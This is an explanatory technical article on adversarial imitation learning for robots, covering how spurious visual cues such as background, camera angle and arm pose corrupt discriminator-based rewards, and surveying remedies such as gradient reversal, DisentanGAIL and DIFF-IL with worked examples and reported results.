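# Spurious features and discriminator shortcuts in visual adversarial imitation

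## How a discriminator becomes a reward, and how an irrelevant cue spoils it

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot arm controlled by software, learns a behaviour from recordings of an expert. The expert may be another program or a person steering the arm with a hand controller. Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error, needs a reward, a number at each step that measures how well the agent is doing. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but for a task like "put the red block on the blue one", it takes a good deal of engineering to design a reward that rises smoothly as the arm gets closer to success. Imitation learning is attractive because nobody has to write that reward.

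Behaviour cloning, the most direct method, uses supervised learning on the expert's observations and actions to train a policy, a neural network that maps each observation to the next action. The survey *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta et al., 2025) explains why such policies are fragile. One wrong action takes the agent into a situation that the demonstrations do not cover, where its next action is little better than a guess, and it drifts further away. Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to recover the reward that the expert was maximising, then trains an agent on it. But many different rewards explain the same behaviour, and many of these algorithms must solve a full reinforcement learning problem in every iteration of an outer loop.

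*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, which trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's and uses its score as the agent's reward. On most of the harder simulated tasks, the agent reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On a simulated humanoid it matched the expert, while behaviour cloning never passed 60%. The expert was another program trained in the same simulator, so hardly anything except behaviour could separate its data from the agent's. With camera images, the discriminator can also use differences unrelated to behaviour.

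### The loop

Adversarial imitation, whose standard form is GAIL, starts with a fixed set of expert recordings and an untrained policy, then repeats four steps.

1. The current policy acts in the environment, and the software stores what the agent observes.
2. The discriminator $D$ trains on a mixture of expert frames, with the label 1, and agent frames, with the label 0. Its output $D(s)$, between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that frame $s$ came from the expert.
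3. A formula turns $D(s)$ into a reward for each frame the agent visited.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that it collects more of this reward, and the loop returns to step 1.

The agent supplies far more of the data than the expert. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) report in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that, on standard simulated tasks, GAIL needs as few as 200 expert steps, from four recordings, but up to 25 million steps by the agent. Each frame's label records only whether it came from the expert or the agent, and nobody marks frames as good or bad.

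In step 2 the discriminator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[\log(1-D(s))],$$

the average log-probability that it assigns to the correct label, over expert frames and over agent frames. (Ho and Ermon's own paper has the labels the other way round, so that a high $D$ means "agent" and $\log D$ is a cost. The algorithm is the same.) Let $p_E(s)$ and $p_A(s)$ be the frequencies of frame $s$ in the expert's and the agent's data. The frame contributes $p_E \log D + p_A \log(1-D)$ to the total. Setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives $p_E/D = p_A/(1-D)$, and hence

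$$D^*(s) = \frac{p_E(s)}{p_E(s)+p_A(s)}.$$

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) proves that the optimal discriminator for an image-generating network scores each image by its probability under the real data, divided by the sum of its probabilities under the real and generated data. GAIL takes its name and adversarial training from these networks. With the expert's frames as the real data and the agent's frames as the generated data, a frame equally common in both scores one half, and a frame that only the expert produces scores 1.

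Two formulas for step 3 are common. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) uses $-\log(1-D)$ for robot manipulation from camera images, and *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) uses $\log D - \log(1-D)$. With the ideal discriminator, the second formula equals $\ell = \log(p_E/p_A)$, the log-ratio of the two frequencies, which is positive where the expert goes more often than the agent and negative where the agent goes more often. The first formula then equals $\log(1+e^{\ell})$, as *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) sets out. This is close to $\ell$ when $\ell$ is large and flattens towards zero when $\ell$ is very negative.

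Each formula has its own bias. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that $-\log(1-D)$ is never negative, so it rewards the agent for every extra step, and the agent may loop near the expert's states without finishing the task. The log-ratio tends to be negative early in training, when the discriminator separates the two sets easily, and agents then often learn to end the episode to avoid further negative rewards.

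### Two kinds of feature, and what the agent can do about them

A task-relevant feature is a property of an observation that indicates how well the task is going, such as a block in the gripper. A spurious feature separates expert data from agent data without indicating how well the task is going. For example, a lamp might have been on when the expert's demonstrations were recorded and off when the agent trained. A discriminator that uses the lamp meets its objective, because the lamp's state correctly identifies the source of each frame. The error occurs in step 3, when the discriminator's prediction of the source is used to measure how well the agent did.

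The effect of a spurious cue depends on whether the agent can influence it. Żołna and colleagues single out features the agent cannot control, such as overall brightness or the starting position of objects, as especially troublesome because they lower the reward whatever the agent does. Other spurious features, such as the pose of the arm or the speed of a movement, do respond to the agent's actions and can draw the policy towards them. Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, illustrate this with an image classifier that tells cows from camels by the background. A camera operator who used the classifier's output to decide where to point the camera might end up filming parts of the scene with no animal in them.

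### A worked example

Suppose a robot's task is to hold a block, and the block is held in 80% of expert frames and 20% of agent frames. If nothing else differs between the two sets, the ideal discriminator outputs $0.8/(0.8+0.2) = 0.8$ for a frame where the block is held and 0.2 for a frame where it isn't.

Now suppose the background differs too, with the agent's background appearing in all of the agent's frames and 1% of the expert's, independently of whether the block is held. Frames with that background and the block held have frequency $0.8 \times 0.01 = 0.008$ for the expert and 0.2 for the agent, so $D = 0.008/0.208 \approx 0.038$. When the block is not held, the frequencies are 0.002 and 0.8, so $D \approx 0.0025$. The agent never sees any other background, so it can learn only from these two scores.

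| Agent's frame | Ideal $D$ | $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log D-\log(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held, background the same for both | 0.80 | 1.61 | 1.39 |
| Not held, background the same for both | 0.20 | 0.22 | −1.39 |
| Held, background differs | 0.038 | 0.039 | −3.22 |
| Not held, background differs | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | −5.99 |

Without the background cue, the reward $-\log(1-D)$ is 1.39 higher when the block is held than when it isn't. With the cue, the difference is 0.037, about 38 times smaller. Holding the block still gets the higher reward, so one could in principle multiply the reward by 38, but this would also amplify every small error in the discriminator's output. Without rescaling, the smaller difference is weighed against the entropy bonus, a term in GAIL's objective that rewards the policy for acting at random and does not shrink along with the reward.

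With the log-ratio, by contrast, holding the block is worth 2.77 more than not holding it, with or without the background cue. The background multiplies the expert's frequency by 0.01 in every frame the agent can reach, which adds the same constant, $\log 0.01 = -4.61$, to every reward. When episodes have a fixed length, this constant doesn't change which policy is best. When the agent can end an episode early, it matters a lot, because holding the block now gives a reward of -3.22 per step instead of 1.39, while stopping gives 0.

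A cue has a different effect if the agent can control it. If the person who recorded the demonstrations habitually kept the robot's elbow high, it might be up in 90% of expert frames and 10% of agent frames. Raising the elbow would then increase the log-ratio reward by 4.39, more than holding the block does, so an agent that follows the reward will raise its elbow first. Once it does so as often as the expert, the cue no longer separates the two sets and its reward vanishes. The agent can therefore remove the reward for a cue it controls, provided it can match the cue and still do the task, but it cannot do this for the background.

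### Why a trained network does worse than the ideal one

An uncontrollable cue does not spoil the log-ratio reward if the discriminator is ideal and has exact frequencies. A trained network falls short of this ideal in ways that make each other worse.

One problem is saturation. To preserve the gap of 2.77, the network has to distinguish scores of 0.038 and 0.0025, both of which mean it is nearly certain the frame is the agent's. The problem is worse if the expert's recordings never show the agent's background, because then $p_E$ is zero for every frame the agent visits, both log-ratios are minus infinity, and the ideal gap is undefined. The network's output then depends on how long and how hard it is trained. In *TAD*, Zhu and Wang (2026) saw a discriminator's accuracy approach 0.998 within a few steps while the robot policy it was meant to teach did not improve.

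Once the network uses the background, it also gains little from learning about the block. Without the background cue, using the block raises the discriminator's objective from −1.386 to −1.001, a gain of 0.385. With the background cue, adding the block raises it from −0.056 to −0.048, a gain of 0.008, about one forty-seventh as large. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) describes the general mechanism. Under the cross-entropy loss, which is the discriminator's objective with the sign reversed, an example that the network already classifies correctly contributes almost nothing to further learning. When a strong feature is enough to classify most examples correctly early in training, little gradient remains for learning a weaker one.

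They show this on a toy problem with two classes of points in two dimensions. When no straight line separated the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both dimensions. When the points were shifted slightly to open a narrow gap between the classes along the horizontal axis, the network ignored the vertical axis entirely. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not help, but a penalty on the size of the network's raw outputs did. An earlier paper, *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), reports a test in which a light cue was added to images. The network classified the altered images perfectly but failed on unaltered ones, because it had learned only the cue.

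The shortage of demonstrations is another problem. In the example, the discriminator can learn the block's value against the agent's background only by comparing the agent's frames with the 1% of expert frames that share that background. Żołna and colleagues collected 100 demonstrations per task. If each demonstration has a single background, on average only one of the 100 would provide this evidence, and there is about a 37% chance that none would. A small set of recordings also adds other cues, because a network can memorise it, as their discriminators did with the starting positions of the blocks.

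Żołna and colleagues measured the effect of a completely spoiled reward by replacing the discriminator with a fixed rule that gave 1 to every expert frame and 0 to every agent frame, as a discriminator with a perfect spurious cue would. On a simple block-lifting task, the agents ended with roughly half the reward of agents trained with the paper's corrected method. With two irrelevant blocks on the table, they averaged less than 5 out of a possible 200. The agents probably learned to lift at all partly because the training set-up mixed the expert's recordings into the agent's stored experience, so they still had frames worth 1 to learn from.

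### Why success makes it worse

Early in training, an agent behaves so unlike an expert that almost any feature tells them apart, and task-relevant features work as well as spurious ones. Żołna and colleagues argue that this changes as the agent improves. Its frames come to resemble the expert's in every respect relevant to the task, so the discriminator has to rely on the spurious differences that remain.

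| Agent holds the block in | Log-ratio gain from holding | Accuracy using the block alone | Accuracy using the background alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of frames | 2.77 | 80% | 99.5% |
| 50% of frames | 1.39 | 65% | 99.5% |
| 80% of frames | 0 | 50% | 99.5% |

The fall in the second column is acceptable in itself, because GAIL aims to match the expert's behaviour and an agent that has matched it should have nothing more to gain. The problem is in the third and fourth columns. At 50% the agent still has much to learn, but the block is already a poor basis for classification, so a network that is still reducing its loss will do so by using other parts of the image.

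Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, reached the same diagnosis and put the blame on the labels. When the agent succeeds, its successful frames still go into training with the label "agent", so the discriminator has to find some ground for telling one success from another. The only grounds left are things like lighting. They propose to treat agent frames as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. If a share $\eta$ of the agent's frames are successes, then the loss on all agent frames as negatives is $\eta$ times the loss on the successes plus $(1-\eta)$ times the loss on the failures. Nobody knows which frames are the successes, but expert frames can stand in for them, and subtraction then gives the loss on the failures alone:

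$$(1-\eta)\,L_{\text{failures}} = L_{\text{agent}} - \eta\,L_{\text{expert}},$$

where each $L$ is the loss from treating those frames as negatives. In their experiments, which included robot manipulation from pixels, this beat a strong GAIL baseline by a wide margin. The substitution does assume that the expert's frames look like the agent's own successes. It removes the pressure that comes from mislabelled successes. A systematic difference in background breaks the assumption, and there the correction has much less to offer.

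### Why an image generator is less exposed

Generative adversarial networks play the same game and have been very successful with images, because the generator can correct the cues that the discriminator uses. In the original design of Goodfellow and colleagues, the generator turns random noise into a complete picture, and the discriminator compares such pictures with real ones. The generator learns from gradients that pass back through the discriminator into every pixel. If the discriminator relies on brightness, these gradients move the generator towards the right brightness until the cue stops working. The discriminator must then use another difference, which the generator can also remove. With enough capacity on both sides, the game ends with $D = 1/2$ everywhere.

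A robot's policy controls far less. It outputs joint velocities or gripper commands, and the physics of the scene and the camera produce the picture. As Kostrikov and colleagues note, the policy receives a reward for each step, with no gradient to indicate which part of the image lowered it. Żołna and colleagues suggest that spurious associations may therefore be more severe in motor control than in image generation, and the example supports this. Even if the agent imitates perfectly and holds the block in exactly 80% of frames, the ideal discriminator still gives every one of its frames a score of about 0.01 and classifies with 99.5% accuracy, so that accuracy cannot be used during training to distinguish a perfect imitator from a useless one.

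Image generators face a temporary version of the problem. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that early in training, the discriminator rejects the generator's crude pictures so confidently that $\log(1-D)$ goes flat and the generator stops learning. They instead had the generator maximise $\log D$, which gives much stronger gradients. The nearest equivalent for a robot is to replace $-\log(1-D)$ with the log-ratio, but this restores the difference in reward between a held block and a dropped one only if the discriminator has learned to tell them apart.

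## Demonstrations filmed from another angle or in other colours

If one camera films the expert and another films the agent, every expert frame differs from every agent frame, which is the strongest form of the background cue in the worked example. Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017), in *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, proposed a remedy that most later methods extend or use as a baseline. In their problem, the agent watches the expert from outside and is not told which of its own frames correspond to which of the expert's. They expected plain GAIL to fail because the discriminator would classify frames by their setting.

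### Making the features useless for telling the settings apart

Stadie and colleagues split the discriminator into three networks.

- The feature extractor $F$ turns a frame $o$ into a short vector $F(o)$.
- The expert classifier $R$ reads these features and estimates whether the behaviour is the expert's. Its output becomes the reward.
- The domain classifier $D$ reads the same features and predicts the domain label $d$, that is, which setting the frame comes from.

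The aim is to minimise the expert classifier's loss $L_R$ subject to

$$I(F(o);\,d)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. With two equally common settings it runs from 0, when the features give no hint of the setting, to 1, when they always reveal it.

Mutual information is hard to compute for a network's features, so the domain classifier takes its place: if a well-trained classifier can only guess the setting, the features presumably contain little about it. The domain classifier therefore trains to lower its own loss $L_D$, while the extractor trains to raise it. To do both in one pass, they put a function between the two networks that leaves the features unchanged on the way forward and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back, a device that Ganin and Lempitsky had introduced in computer vision.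 With learning rate $\eta$, the extractor's parameters then change by

$$\theta_F \leftarrow \theta_F - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_R}{\partial \theta_F} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_D}{\partial \theta_F}\right).$$

The first term favours features that help to recognise expert behaviour, and the second penalises features that help to recognise the setting. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Because $\lambda$ is fixed, the objective penalises information about the setting without forcing it to zero.

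The expert classifier receives the features of two frames at times $t$ and $t+4$. A single frame showing a point far from its target could mean a bad policy or an unlucky starting position. The second frame shows whether the point is getting closer. Klein, Singla and Weinberger (2023), in *Active Third-Person Imitation Learning*, recall a clearer example from earlier work, in which an agent has to run a circle clockwise. An agent running the other way visits the same positions, so single frames are not enough to distinguish the two. Stadie and colleagues tried several gaps between the frames. Little changes between frames when the gap is short, and with a very long gap the agent did worse than with single frames. No gap was best on every task, but four steps worked well on all of them. The domain classifier receives only the frame at time $t$.

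### Why the method needs failed demonstrations

In ordinary GAIL, all expert frames come from the expert's setting and all agent frames from the agent's, so features that carry no information about the setting can't distinguish the expert from the agent either. Stadie and colleagues avoid this by also recording a non-expert in the expert's setting. The camera angle still differs between the settings, but it can't be used to tell success from failure within the expert's setting.

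The block example shows how much this helps. Suppose the block is held in 80% of expert frames, 20% of failed-demonstration frames and 20% of agent frames, and each source supplies a third of the training frames. As a rough model of gradient reversal, suppose the extractor keeps a cue, considered on its own, if the information it carries about the expert label, in bits, exceeds $\lambda$ times the information it carries about the domain label.

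| Training data | Cue | Bits about expert label | Bits about domain label | Cue disappears when λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and agent, half each | Block | 0.28 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Expert and agent, half each | Camera | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Failures added, agent holds block in 20% of frames | Block | 0.25 | 0.06 | 3.9 |
| Failures added, agent holds block in 20% of frames | Camera | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
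| Failures added, agent holds block in 80% of frames | Block | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Failures added, agent holds block in 80% of frames | Camera | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.27 |

No value of $\lambda$ removes the camera cue and keeps the block cue unless the data include failed demonstrations. When they do, the two cues are equally useful for recognising the expert, but the camera cue carries about fourteen times as much information about the setting, so any $\lambda$ between 0.27 and 3.9 works.

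That range shrinks as the agent improves. As in ordinary GAIL, the block becomes less useful to the expert classifier once the agent holds it as often as the expert does. The block also starts to reveal the setting again, because the expert's setting contains failures and the agent's has hardly any. Block and setting are exactly independent only while the agent's success rate equals the average over the expert's setting, which is 50% here. The remedy therefore depends on which failures were recorded, and on whether one fixed $\lambda$ suits both the beginning and the end of training.

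### Point, reacher and pendulum

Stadie and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks with 50 by 50 pixel images. In the point task, a dot has to reach a target, and the settings differ in camera angle (by about 40 degrees) and target colour. In the reacher task, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target, and the arm's length differs too. The new camera angle also turns about 30% of a largely grey background black. In the pendulum task, the agent has to balance a pole, and only the pole's colour differs.

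Averaged over five runs, the agent learned a reasonable policy on all three tasks, after an unstable start in which the penalty disrupted the reward. As expected, GAIL did modestly better with demonstrations from the agent's own viewpoint. A policy trained from the expert's viewpoint and then moved to the other setting failed badly. Removing the domain classifier sharply reduced performance on every task, while removing the second frame reduced it only slightly.

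If the weight $\lambda$ was too low, learning was slower and the features still revealed the setting. If it was too high, the extractor destroyed information so quickly that no accurate reward could form. As the difference in camera angle grew, the final reward fell roughly in a straight line on the point task and varied more erratically on the reacher task.

For the pendulum, they changed only the colour because the method failed when they moved the camera. They attributed the failure to the lack of a target in the scene, which left the features with too little information once information about the setting was removed. In the other two tasks, the network can use the gap between the dot or arm and its target, which closes on success from any camera angle. A pendulum offers little except its tilt, and moving the camera can change how tilted the pole looks, so the part of the image that shows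 success also depends on the camera angle.

These tasks are small, and the visual mismatch affected only the discriminator, which works from images. Policies in this line of work still receive exact positions and velocities, as Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*.

### Limiting the information instead of forbidding it

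Cetin and Celiktutan (2021), in *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints*, object to the zero constraint. In their toy example each observation has two digits. The first is 1 in the expert's setting and 0 in the agent's, and the second is 1 when the target has been reached. The expert is at the target in four of its six observations and the agent in one of six. An encoder that discards the first digit, as it should, and keeps the second still gives some information about the setting, because an observation at the target comes from the expert four times in five, and one away from the target only two times in seven. To bring the mutual information between its output and the setting to exactly zero, the encoder has to give the same output for every observation.

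The example leaves out the failed demonstrations. Including them would reduce this leak but, as the table shows, would remove it only by coincidence. Cetin and Celiktutan recognise that Stadie's method never enforces the constraint exactly and therefore works as a heuristic.

Their own method, DisentanGAIL, sets two limits on the mutual information between features and domain label.

- Over the expert's demonstrations and the agent's own frames, it must stay below 1 bit, in practice 0.99. The features may reveal the setting to some degree, because doing the task well and being in the expert's setting really do go together.
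- Over extra recordings in which neither the expert nor the agent attempts the task, it must stay near 0, in practice 0.001. Random movements serve for this. Nobody is succeeding in either setting, so whatever separates the recordings should be irrelevant and the encoder can safely discard it.

An additional network estimates the mutual information by learning to score true pairs of feature and label above randomly matched pairs. The weight on the 0.99 limit grows by a factor of 1.5 whenever the estimate exceeds the limit and shrinks by the same factor when the estimate falls below half the limit, so the method doesn't need one fixed $\lambda$.

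A network's estimate can be too low, though. Cetin and Celiktutan found that the encoder could retain information about the setting in a form that the estimator temporarily failed to detect. They therefore train two estimators and use the higher estimate, and they limit how sharply the expert classifier's output can change with its input. Removing both precautions lowered the score for a changed appearance and body from 0.86 to 0.76 on the reacher task and from 0.92 to 0.75 on the pendulum. Stadie's domain classifier has the same weakness, since an extractor can make one classifier fail without removing the information.

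Each agent's score is scaled so that 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the expert. In the tests below, both the look of the scene and the build of the agent differed from those in the demonstrations.

| Task | DisentanGAIL | Same network, Stadie's penalty | Same network, no protection | Stadie's original code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Pendulum | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
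| Hopper | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Pusher | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.66 | −0.02 |
| Striker | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

The last column makes gradient reversal look worse than it is. On the reacher task with no difference between the settings, the original code scored 0.25 and the unprotected network 0.99. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from slow learning, and five times as much experience raised the original code's score to 0.68. It is fairer to compare the columns that share a network, where the penalty beat no protection on every task and the two limits beat the penalty.

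The 0.99 limit is very loose. A feature with 0.99 bits of information about the setting could still identify it about 99.9% of the time, so one would expect most of the protection to come from the limit on random recordings. The experiments partly support this. On a reacher task in which only the camera angle differed, by 14 degrees, the score was 0.89 with both limits, 0.59 without the random recordings and 0.20 with no protection. Tightening the 0.99 limit to 0.01 bits lowered the reacher score with both differences from 0.86 to 0.58 and the pendulum score from 0.92 to 0.63. The tighter the limit was, the less information the features carried about the true reward, which is the erasure that the toy example predicts.

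One weakness of the near-zero limit is that it assumes random behaviour makes equal progress in both settings. If the agent's arm is longer than the expert's, random movements may bring it near the target more often, and the limit would then push the encoder to discard information about closeness to the target.

### What stayed in the features

Choi, Chae and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning with Visual Observation*, tested whether Stadie's method and DisentanGAIL remove information about the setting from their features. They trained both methods to transfer a reaching task from a two-jointed arm to a three-jointed one, then plotted the features in two dimensions. With Stadie's method, random behaviour in the two settings landed in different regions, although it should overlap once that information is gone. With DisentanGAIL, the three-jointed arm's random behaviour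 never overlapped with expert behaviour, although some random movements resemble the expert's. Both patterns suggest that some information about the setting remains, but they are only weak evidence because such plots distort distances.

Their remedy is to encode that information separately. Each setting has one encoder for behaviour and another for appearance, and a generator is trained to rebuild the image from both sets of features. The generator also combines behaviour features from one setting with appearance features from the other, and the encoders are trained to recover the same features from the resulting image. Rebuilding fails if the encoders drop task information, and recovery after the swap fails if the behaviour features contain appearance information. The generator can also produce images of the expert's behaviour in the agent's setting, and a separate discriminator compares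 these with the agent's own frames to produce the reward.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Invariant Per-Frame Feature Extraction for Cross-Domain Imitation Learning with Visual Observations*, trace the leftover information to the use of image sequences. Earlier methods aligned clips of several frames, which can differ in many more ways than single frames. Their own method, DIFF-IL, first aligns single frames, using a shared encoder, a discriminator trained to tell the settings apart, and decoders that must rebuild each image. Another discriminator then aligns sequences of four frame features, because the settings can still differ in speed or step size. Weighting frame and sequence alignment equally gave the best results in every task they checked, and the method failed to adapt with sequence alignment alone.

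DIFF-IL also changes the reward. A classifier trained only to separate expert from random behaviour may score behaviour slightly better than random as highly as expert behaviour. Kim and colleagues therefore train a second classifier on time labels, which rise from 0.5 at the start of an expert episode to 1 at its end and are 0 for random behaviour. The reward is $-\log(1-F_{\text{seq}}F_{\text{time}})$, where $F_{\text{seq}}$ and $F_{\text{time}}$ are the outputs of the two classifiers, so it is highest for behaviour that resembles the expert's late in an episode.

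DIFF-IL was tested on 14 transfers between simulated bodies, such as from a two-legged walker to a cheetah. It had the best average return in 12, tied in one and lost one narrowly to the method of Choi and colleagues. When the cheetah copied the walker, the returns were 4.54 for DIFF-IL, 2.78 for Choi's method, 1.38 for Stadie's and 0.06 for DisentanGAIL. When the walker copied the cheetah, DIFF-IL reached 2.84 and none of the other three exceeded 0.12. Changing the body is a far bigger mismatch than changing the camera or colours, so the older methods' near-zero scores are weak evidence of how they handle the milder mismatches for which Stadie's was designed.

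The time labels also introduce a spurious cue. In the reacher task, the arm starts out pointing right, so the expert recordings contain fewer leftward movements. Kim and colleagues report that rightward movements received higher time scores as a result, even though the direction of movement is unrelated to how well the arm is reaching for its target.

Too much alignment hurt performance here too, when the three-joint arm learned from the two-joint arm with a large alignment weight. The researchers' explanation is that the encoder aligned the features so thoroughly that it lost what distinguishes an expert. They searched weights from 0.01 to 10 for the encoder and from 0.01 to 50 for the discriminator, and chose the best for each pair of tasks. In simulation, the true reward can be used to choose the weights, but a user who turns to imitation because no reward exists has to judge from the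 features whether alignment has gone too far.

### Comparing frames that show the same situation

The methods described so far all compare the overall distribution of features in the two settings. That distribution depends on what the images look like and on how often each situation occurs. If the expert holds the block in 80% of frames and the agent in 20%, an encoder can make the two distributions equal only by making frames where the block is held harder to distinguish from frames where it isn't. The reconstruction losses discourage this but don't remove the incentive.

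Liu and Cao (2025), in *State-Conditional Adversarial Learning*, remove it by aligning features situation by situation. They require that for every state $x$ of the system, such as a car's position and heading on a track,

$$p_{\text{source}}(z\mid x)=p_{\text{target}}(z\mid x),$$

where $z$ is the feature vector, the source is the setting with an expert and the target is the one without. Frames with the block held must then look alike in both settings, and so must frames without it, but the two groups can stay as far apart as they like. The discriminator receives the features together with the state. Since the states themselves may be more common in one setting, a correction divides out their estimated frequencies.

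They prove that if the alignment is perfect and both settings have the same dynamics, a policy imitates the expert equally well in both. For imperfect alignment, they show that the imitation error in the target setting is at most the source error plus a term that grows with the square root of $L+\sigma$, where $L$ is the remaining misalignment and $\sigma$ is the divergence between the raw images of the two settings. This bound is much less informative than the result for perfect alignment, because $\sigma$ is infinite if the two settings never produce the same image, which is the normal case with a different camera. Liu and Cao argue that normalising the data keeps $\sigma$ small, but they show this only for observations that are linear functions of the state with Gaussian noise.

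Their experiments used a racing simulator with tracks of the same shape and very different scenery. Across 20 policies that imitated the expert almost perfectly in the source setting, the estimated misalignment correlated strongly with performance in the target setting. The method then received between 128 and 2,048 unlabelled frames from the target setting. With as few as 256, it kept the car on the track about as long as DAgger, which had full access to the target setting and trains on the expert's correct action in every situation the learner reaches. In the test closest to the erasure problem, the target frames came from a slow, cautious controller and the demonstrations from a fast one, and the policy still learned to race at high speed in both settings.

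The method trains a policy to copy expert actions directly and learns no reward, so nobody has shown that the same alignment would fix a discriminator. It also needs the true state of every frame in both settings. This is awkward for adversarial imitation, because if the true states of both the expert and the agent were available, one could train the discriminator on them and not use images at all. *LACE* (2026) uses a correspondence that is easier to obtain. The parts of a dexterous robot hand match those of a human hand one to one, so LACE trains the features of human and robot images that show the same pose to be similar. It also learns a policy rather than a reward.

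Filming the expert from several angles does not by itself solve the problem. Klein and colleagues prove that if the reward is a non-linear function of the scene's features, an agent can match the expert perfectly from every viewpoint and still do arbitrarily worse, even when the viewpoints together show everything. For example, one camera might show whether the gripper is closed and another whether it is above the block, in a task that needs both at once. An agent that does each as often as the expert, but at different moments, would still match the expert in each camera's view.

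### Translating the images instead

Burnwal and colleagues distinguish methods that learn shared features from methods that map one setting onto the other. Yang and colleagues use the second approach, without a discriminator. They train one network to translate the agent's images into the expert's setting and another to predict the next frame of expert videos. The reward is the probability that the second network assigns to the agent's translated frames. They train the translator on random behaviour in both settings, so it relies on the same assumption as DisentanGAIL's near-zero limit.

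They compared the prediction reward with Stadie's approach, rebuilt on DreamerV3, a much stronger reinforcement learning algorithm than the original used. The agent now had to act from images, and the expert differed from it only in colour on eight tasks and in body thickness on three. Stadie's approach settled early on a bad solution, so they stopped it after 5 million steps instead of 10 million. A GAIL-style discriminator that compared the agent's frames with translated expert frames also did poorly. That version had no domain classifier, so at least part of the trouble probably comes from adversarial training on images rather than from gradient reversal. The prediction reward did better on most tasks, but it depends on good translation. A modest loss of translation quality made the agent fail completely at balancing a pole.

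Viewpoint is also a problem for policies with no discriminator. *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies* (Nakura, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reports that current visual imitation policies are still brittle when the camera moves. Policies performed better across viewpoints when the network kept detailed features for the different parts of the image and when the part that chooses actions took part in the geometric reasoning. A policy built this way transferred from simulation to a real robot with randomly placed cameras, without further training. These design choices preserve spatial detail that a network can use to work out where things are, whereas gradient reversal tries to remove the viewpoint from the features.

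## Hiding the robot arm from the discriminator

Even when the expert and the agent use the same camera, robot and table, the way the arm moves can reveal which of them is in control. In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for Diverse Visuomotor Skills*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2018) recorded demonstrations with a 3D motion controller, a hand-held device for steering the gripper. Their agent sets the speed of nine joints, six in the arm and three in the fingers, twenty times a second. On five of their six tasks, it started training by drawing those speeds at random, with a standard deviation of about 0.37 on a scale from −1 to 1, so its arm probably shook while the person's moved smoothly. People also have habits, such as always reaching from the same side, that don't affect whether the block ends up in the right place.

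Let $x$ be the positions of the objects in a frame and $a$ the pose of the arm. The log-ratio reward of an ideal discriminator then splits in two:

$$\log\frac{p_E(x,a)}{p_A(x,a)}=\log\frac{p_E(x)}{p_A(x)}+\log\frac{p_E(a\mid x)}{p_A(a\mid x)}.$$

The first term compares how often the expert and the agent bring the objects into this arrangement. The second compares how they hold the arm once the objects are there. In the earlier worked example, these terms were the 2.77 for holding the block and the 4.39 for raising the elbow. If the discriminator receives only $x$, the second term disappears and the agent can hold its arm in any pose. Copying how the expert holds and moves the arm would also remove the term, but it would take up much of the agent's training, and random exploration makes smooth movement harder.

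### Motion capture from a different body

Research on simulated walking, including *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation* (Merel, Tassa and colleagues, 2017), gave Zhu and colleagues the idea of hiding information from the discriminator. In that paper, the experts were people recorded in a motion-capture studio, and the agent was a simulated humanoid with 56 controllable joint angles. The humanoid had the proportions of one of those people, but its weight and strength were guesses, and many clips came from other people. In some recordings the feet sank into the floor or floated above it, which was physically impossible for the simulated body.

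Merel and colleagues first gave the discriminator everything the policy received, namely the joint angles, the joint velocities and the velocity of the body. The humanoid learned to walk badly, with jerky arms. They suggested that small errors in the joint angles add up along the chain from torso to hand, so comparing angles is a poor way to judge where the hand ends up. The humanoid also can't exactly reproduce the physically impossible recordings, so some difference between expert and agent always remains in the joint data, much like the background in the worked example.

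They then limited the discriminator to the body's velocity and rotation, measured relative to the pelvis, and the vectors from the pelvis to the hands, feet and head. This gave it 21 numbers per frame instead of 115. Walking improved a lot, with less than 30 seconds of human data. Some policies learned a drunken or chicken-like gait from a single clip of about ten seconds, though this didn't work for every clip. The evidence for the restriction itself is fairly weak. They judged quality by watching videos, and they changed the policy's inputs at the same time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the discriminator's smaller input.

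They also withheld the expert's actions from the discriminator. Motion capture doesn't record the forces that produced a movement, and the same forces would move a different body differently. On a simple two-legged walker, where they had the expert's actions, the agent learned equally well without them. They explained that two successive states largely determine the action between them.

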